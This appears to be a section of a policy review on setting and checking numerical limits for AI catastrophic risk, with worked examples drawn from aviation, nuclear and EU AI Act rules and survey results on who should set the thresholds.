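The five invented experts agreed with each other more than the nine real ones did, especially about very capable AI. Murray and colleagues point out that this could be genuine agreement or a lack of variety. A lack of variety seems more likely, because all five were the same model, and assigning it different job descriptions did not give it different evidence. Averaging their answers therefore does little to correct an error that the model makes in every role.

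## How are risk estimates compared with limits of acceptable risk?

To judge whether an estimated risk is acceptable, somebody has to set a limit and decide what counts as meeting it. This is difficult when the estimate is a wide range and comes from a company that wants to meet the limit. Regulators in older industries have set such limits for decades. Researchers have proposed similar limits for AI, but their proposals mostly describe the form a limit should take without giving a number.

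### A single limit

Under the simplest rule, a company can't go ahead until its risk estimate is within a single limit. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates again. The US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, from a 1988 document, works roughly like this. Many regulators also limit the risk to any one person, and Koessler and colleagues found that they often set this limit at a one-in-a-million chance of death per year.

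A limit makes sense only for a stated set of accidents. American regulators used to apply a limit of 30 in a million separately to three dangers of a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 they switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is close to the previous total of 90 in a million. An AI regulator with a limit for all misuse would likewise need a stricter one for biological misuse alone. If the same limit applied to each type of misuse, a developer could divide misuse into ten types and be allowed ten times the total risk.

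The limit must also specify a time period and an area. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months for AI because it fits the business year, but they point out that developing a biological weapon can take longer, so a 12-month period would leave out some attacks. American nuclear regulators count the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and the risk to the population within 50 miles. AI developers have users worldwide, so a limit for AI would probably have to cover harm anywhere.

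### Three zones

Many regulators use two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, while a risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable and the operator doesn't have to reduce it. The operator must make any risk between the two limits "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which usually means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. In the British nuclear industry in 2020, the upper limit was a 1 in 10,000 chance per plant-year that a member of the public would die, and the lower limit was 1 in a million.

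Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there. This risk is in the middle zone, and the expected number of deaths is 0.02 a year. A new valve would halve that number. If the regulator values preventing a death at $10 million, the valve is worth $100,000 a year. If it costs $150,000 a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the plant would probably still have to install it, because the cost is only slightly more than the benefit, but the plant would not have to install a valve that costs $5 million a year.

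The scheme comes from a British law of 1974 and has spread to shipping and aerospace. Critics say that "reasonably practicable" is vague and that the principle can lead to excessive caution. For AI, it would have a clear advantage over a single limit, because a developer whose risk was just under the upper limit would still have to reduce it further where reasonably practicable.

### Curves for accidents of different sizes

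A limit on each person's risk treats 1,000 separate deaths the same as one disaster that kills 1,000 people. Regulators who want to treat them differently use an F/N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. The regulator draws a line on the graph, and a plant's whole curve has to stay below it.

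The Dutch nuclear regulator's 2020 guide permits an accident with ten deaths once in 100,000 years, and the permitted frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths.

| Deaths | Dutch limit per year | An invented plant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 250,000 | Passes |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 million | Fails |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 2 billion | Passes |

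The plant would have to reduce the frequency of its medium-sized accidents, although it does well on the smallest and the largest.

If the limit fell only in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident with 1,000 deaths could happen once in 10 million years, and the expected number of deaths would be the same for accidents of every size. The Dutch rule allows such an accident only a hundredth as often, so in effect a death in an accident that kills 1,000 people counts 100 times as much as a death in one that kills ten.

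Regulators in other industries disagree about how much extra weight to give large accidents. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable frequencies from one in a million per year, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion per year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Other industries therefore don't share a single limit that an AI regulator could copy.

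### Which figure has to meet the limit

An estimate of AI risk that reflects its uncertainty is usually a distribution rather than a single number. Suppose analysts describe the yearly frequency of some catastrophe with a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the value by the same factor. The median is 1 in 100,000, so they think the true frequency is equally likely to be higher or lower than that. The 95th percentile is 1 in 1,000, so they think there is a 5 percent chance that the true frequency is above 1 in 1,000.

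The 95th percentile is 100 times the median. The width of a lognormal distribution, σ, is the natural logarithm of that factor divided by 1.645, the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve to its 95th percentile:

σ = ln(100) / 1.645 ≈ 2.8.

The mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), a factor of about 50 here. The results below are for a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year.

| Figure | Frequency per year | Result |
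|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | Passes by a factor of 10 |
| Mean | 5 in 10,000 | Fails by a factor of 5 |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 1,000 | Fails by a factor of 10 |

A rule that requires the risk to be below 1 in 10,000 must also specify which figure from the risk estimate has to meet that limit. Otherwise, the developer could choose the median and pass.

The median, the mean and the 95th percentile each have a drawback. A developer can pass a test based on the median even when there is a 21 percent chance that the true frequency exceeds the limit, and it gains nothing by investigating the bad cases. The mean suits anyone who wants to know the chance of a catastrophe next year or the expected harm, but about half of this mean comes from a 1 in 400 chance that the frequency is above 2.5 percent a year, and hardly anyone can estimate that part of a distribution well. The 95th percentile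 depends less on the far tail, but a regulator who uses it may block systems that are probably safe.

A developer can sometimes meet the limit by learning more about the risk if the regulator compares the mean or the 95th percentile with the limit. If research lowered the 95th percentile to 1 in 10,000 without changing the median, the mean would fall to about 1 in 37,000, well below the limit. The system would be no safer, but the regulator would have better grounds for approving it.

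Raman and colleagues describe the same choice for uplift trials, where a developer can compare the threshold with either the average uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval. They recommend a larger study if the interval overlaps the threshold. In the trial with 153 novices, the average uplift of about 1.4 times would be below a threshold of 2, but the upper end of the interval, 2.62, would be above it. If the average stayed the same, the trial would need roughly three times as many participants to bring the upper end down to 2.

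### Safety margins

A safety margin is the gap between the limit and the estimated risk at which a company has to act. If estimates in a field are often ten times too low, a regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 might require companies to act when the estimate reaches 1 in 100,000. In the lognormal example, the 95th percentile is 100 times the median, so requiring the median to be at most one hundredth of the limit is the same as requiring the 95th percentile to meet the limit.

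The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues list three kinds of uncertainty that it has to cover:

- *The model may change after the assessment*, for instance when somebody connects it to better tools.
- *The assessment may fall short*, for instance because the testers did not bring out everything the model can do.
- *The safeguards may fail*, because users get round them or switch them off.

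A percentile accounts for a source of uncertainty only if the analysts included it in the distribution. The published cyber models, for example, assume that test scores are accurate, so even their 95th percentile doesn't account for errors in those scores. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies' capability thresholds often have no safety margin.

As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the Code doesn't fix the size of the margin, but others have suggested ways to choose it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts in Oxford, proposes a margin that is proportional to the measurement error in each field and larger for more dangerous systems. Cyber risk might then get a smaller margin than biological risk, because there are more cyber incidents to learn from. Raman and colleagues, at Berkeley, suggest defining the margin for open-weight models in terms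 of ability. If the danger starts when a model matches a human expert in weapons work, the threshold might be halfway to that level. They would also leave safeguards out of some assessments, because people can remove them from an open model.

A large margin also has drawbacks. If every developer has to keep estimated risk 100 times below the limit, some useful and safe models will stay off the market, and the effective limit will be 100 times stricter than the one the public debated.

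### Direct and indirect use

A company can compare each model's estimated risk with the limit before it releases the model. Koessler and colleagues call this direct use of a risk threshold, and it is the usual practice in other industries. With indirect use, the company or a regulator works out which abilities would push risk above the limit and uses them as capability thresholds. Staff then only have to test what a new model can do. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use safety goals to decide what equipment all plants need.

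The earlier bioterrorism example, with one attempt every five years and a one-in-ten chance that a graduate who could make the pathogen would start an epidemic, shows how the indirect method works. If a model raises the share of graduates who could make it by u, the yearly probability of an epidemic rises by

0.2 × u × 0.1 = 0.02 × u.

If the limit on this increase is 1 in 2,000 per year, u can be at most 2.5 percentage points, which is the capability threshold for a model without safeguards. If safeguards prevent four fifths of the uplift, the threshold rises to 12.5 points.

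Uncertainty in the risk model carries over to the threshold. If attempts happen once in 50 years instead of once in five, the threshold without safeguards rises from 2.5 points to 25. But the analysts have to settle this only once, and they can do it before a product is ready for release.

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies use risk thresholds mainly in this indirect way and rely primarily on capability thresholds for their decisions. They considered risk thresholds the better guide in principle. The same limit in deaths or dollars can apply to both cyber and biological risk, whereas capability thresholds in the two fields might permit very different levels of risk without anyone noticing. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But they judged estimates of AI risk too unreliable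 to support a strict rule in either use. For now, exceeding a risk threshold might require a company to inform its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, without automatically stopping the release.

*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post from SaferAI, proposes that companies first state a numerical risk tolerance and then derive pairs of capability thresholds and safeguards that keep the risk below it. The calculation is the same as in indirect use, but the thresholds are based on the number, which in indirect use is only one of several considerations.

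SaferAI's reason is that every capability threshold already implies an unstated level of acceptable risk. The post describes a typical argument about whether a company's safeguards are sufficient. One person worries about a scenario with more than a million deaths. The other puts its probability at about 5 percent and, when pressed, calls that acceptable because not building the system would be at least as risky. They disagreed about whether to accept an expected toll of 50,000 deaths, not about the safeguards, so more tests of the model could not have resolved the argument.

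Caputo and colleagues take a position between these two. They want numerical tiers, each with its own safeguards, for risks that analysts can model, such as cyberattacks. Where estimates are too uncertain, they would use scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions as lower ones. They would use capability thresholds only as a last resort. Within the numerical tiers, a company could have a risk budget and choose the cheapest combination of safeguards that meets it. A regulator who didn't trust companies to do this could prescribe the safeguards instead.

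Raman and colleagues trust likelihood estimates least. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds to be set soon, at conservative levels, based on a combination of capability tests, risk estimates and other evidence. Most of the thresholds they recommend are stated in words, such as a model being "substantially more useful" than existing sources for planning a chemical or biological attack.

The four proposals agree that risk estimates should shape capability thresholds. They are not independent, though, because Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and Jonas Schuett, a co-author of the 2024 paper, both worked on the Oxford memo. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how a wider group of 166 experts rated statements in autumn 2024, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions on deployment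 (1.22 on average), and more weakly that they should help set capability thresholds (0.56). The average was exactly 0 on whether estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have suggested that thresholds are a good idea, so the survey is better evidence on how to use them than on whether to have them.

### Choosing the number

None of these proposals gives a probability of catastrophe that society should accept from AI. Raman and colleagues offer a template with "a corresponding z% increase in the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios" but do not give a value for z. Koessler and colleagues describe three ways regulators in other industries have set numerical limits: copying another industry's limit, inferring one from the risks people already take, and weighing costs against benefits.

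Each method could be used to set a limit on AI risk. The table applies five rules to the same event, a disaster that kills a million of the world's eight billion people. The extrapolations are rough, and no regulator designed these rules for such an event.

| Rule | Highest acceptable chance per year |
|---|---|
| Nobody's risk may exceed that of driving 10,000 miles a year in the US | 87 percent |
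| Nobody's risk may exceed one in a million a year | 0.8 percent |
| One expected death per $2 billion of revenue, for a company with $100 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| The Dutch starting point, falling in proportion to deaths | 1 in 10 billion |
| The Dutch rule, falling with the square of deaths | 1 in a quadrillion |

The first two rules are so lenient because a million deaths are only one for every 8,000 people. A disaster of that size every year would add about as much to an average person's risk as a year of driving. Few people would accept that, which is why regulators have separate limits for large accidents. Driving also differs in that people choose it and get the benefit themselves. The experts in the survey were neutral about basing limits on everyday risks (−0.02).

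The third rule, whose $2 billion figure is invented, resembles one that shipping regulators took from aviation. They calculated aviation companies' revenue per death, using revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. For AI, this would let a company double its acceptable risk by doubling its sales. Revenue also leaves out benefits such as scientific discoveries, and it doesn't show whether the people at risk are the ones who benefit.

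The last two limits are so low that nobody could show that a system meets them. As explained in the argument about flawed analyses, even a one-in-a-million chance that the analysis is badly wrong would far outweigh a calculated risk of one in a quadrillion. A regulator who adopted such a limit would in practice have to either ban the system or accept calculations on trust.

For human extinction, each person's risk equals the probability of the event, so the limit of one in a million a year applies directly. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. Spread evenly over the years, these estimates are about 50 and 400 times the limit. They may be as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor contend. But anyone who applies this limit to AI has to either argue that both estimates are far too high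 or accept that the risk from AI development exceeds the limit.

### Benefits, costs and irreversible mistakes

The calculations above depend on values as well as facts. One dispute is over when to weigh a system's benefits against its risks. Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, and would weigh benefits only at lower levels of risk. Caputo and colleagues think benefits should eventually be part of the decision, because holding back a system that would have cured a disease also leads to deaths. But they find benefits even harder to measure than risks, and would leave them out until the methods improve.

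These positions are closer than they look. Koessler and colleagues point out that regulators should consider benefits when they set the limit, even if they refuse to consider them afterwards. A regulator who expects AI to save many lives can choose a higher limit and then enforce it without exceptions. A limit hardly constrains companies if they can cite benefits to justify exceeding it each time.

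A regulator faces a similar choice when safety measures are expensive. It can raise the limit, or it can keep the limit and consider cost only for risks in the middle zone, as ALARP does. The second option protects people from bearing a very high risk just because it would be expensive to reduce.

Regulators must also decide whether they would rather block some safe systems with a strict limit or allow some dangerous ones with a lenient limit. Koessler and colleagues favour more caution when the harm is large and irreversible. Nobody can reverse a pandemic, whereas a company can still release a model a year late. This supports a stricter limit on deaths than on financial losses, even when an analyst has converted both into dollars.

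### Limits on severity alone

Some rules limit how severe a harm may be, but not how likely. One example is xAI's limit on deaths and damage, which Stelling and colleagues reviewed. Read literally, it would rule out almost any capable model, since there is always some chance that a model contributes to more than 100 deaths. The company therefore has to ignore scenarios it considers too unlikely, which means it applies an undisclosed probability limit.

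The severity-first approach that Gasiola and colleagues see in the EU's AI Act is better because it can still take probability into account. With some exceptions, the Act bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places because of how seriously this interferes with people's rights. The ban does not depend on how often a given system would do harm. For high-risk uses, probability is considered later, when a supplier claims the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk.

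The Act's limits also depend on purpose. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion is similarly severe in both cases, so the exception shows that the legislators also weighed benefits.

Multiplying probability by severity would give different results from screening by severity alone. Suppose one system has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing $1 billion in harm, and another has a 50 percent chance per year of causing $1 million in harm. The expected harms are $1,000 and $500,000 a year. A regulator who looks only at harms above $100 million would examine only the first system. That may be reasonable if the regulator has few staff and the larger harm would be irreversible. But a regulator who judges severity person by person would miss small harms that add up, such as a total loss of $500 million when a million people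 each lose $500.

### Incentives to estimate low

When a product can go on sale only if its estimated risk is below a limit, the company has a reason to produce an estimate just below that limit. An estimate of AI risk contains so many judgements that the company can lower it without stating anything plainly false. The survey participants were more worried about this incentive than about the lack of reliable methods (1.44 against 1.23).

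Gasiola and colleagues warn of a form of risk hacking in which a company keeps its estimate low by collecting little data, however it defines the event. This works if the company estimates the probability of a harm by how often it has occurred in the data, as some statisticians do, because the estimate is zero for a harm that has never occurred. A regulator can remove the incentive by requiring an upper bound, which falls as the company runs more trials without a failure. The 3/n bound is 3 percent after 100 such trials and 0.03 percent after 10,000.

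A developer can also leave out a scenario, or use the lower end of a range where the rule doesn't specify a figure. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, so that a favorable estimate appears alongside the others.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that one group of assessors estimate how much a model helps an attacker think of a biological weapon, another how much it helps acquire materials, and others how much it helps produce, prepare and release the agent. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily tell what answer would bring the total risk under the limit. The person who combines the estimates still can, so that person should be from outside the company.

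### Who sets the limits and checks the estimates

Aviation regulators limit how often catastrophic failures may happen. AI companies mostly set their own limits, although most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe are neither their customers nor their shareholders. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limits and better incentives to choose them well. Caputo and colleagues agree that governments and public deliberation should determine the limits.

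The surveyed experts firmly rejected limits set by AI companies alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected limits set by governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics and affected people (1.08). Some cautioned that members of the public may lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. That would matter more if they were asked for probabilities than if they were asked what risk they would accept. Governments may also disagree with each other. Raman and colleagues note that damage a rich country could withstand might be catastrophic for a poorer one, and a model released in one country can do harm in both.

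The statement with the most support in the survey was that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system meets a threshold (1.56). To do so, they need more than the company's report. The company knows what its model can do and how people use it, while intelligence agencies know more about who might attack and with what resources, so neither can estimate the risk of misuse well alone. Caputo and colleagues suggest that government institutes supply information about threats, but warn that close cooperation could let companies capture their regulators. When much depends on the estimate, the regulator may have to make its own, which requires expertise that few governments have.

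### Whether words are easier to bend

People who favour numerical estimates reply that the danger of manipulation is no reason to prefer words, because words are easier to manipulate. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* makes part of this argument, saying that critics have nothing specific to challenge when a company publishes a threshold without the reasoning behind it.

Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year and an honest estimate is 3 in 10,000. A company whose rule is only that "the risk must be low" can comply by calling this estimate low, but a company with the numerical limit has to change something. If it meets the limit by lowering its estimate of the number of likely attackers from 60 to 20, a reviewer can ask it to justify the change.

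But the company could also make small changes that are hard to see. In a chain of nine steps, lowering each probability by 11.5 percent reduces the total by a factor of three. An estimate of 60 percent would become 53 percent, and one of 50 percent would become 44 percent. In the ransomware model, where the plausible range for one step ran from 20 to 90 percent, no reviewer could call such changes wrong. A detailed numerical model therefore gives a company more places to hide a bias than a verbal rating does, and its result looks more scientific.

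Experience in other industries supports both sides. Car engineers are tempted to choose the lower category when a rating is doubtful, so ordered categories do not remove the incentive to underestimate risk. NASA's managers kept launching shuttles on the basis of a numerical risk estimate that was far too low, but Feynman could show that the number conflicted with other evidence, which he could not have done with a rating of "very low".

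But he did it only after the Challenger accident, when an official commission gave him access to the engineers. A number is harder to distort than a word only if somebody independent can see the inputs before the decision and can reject them. If a company keeps its risk model secret and publishes only "below 1 in 10,000", outsiders can't check that claim any better than they could check "low".
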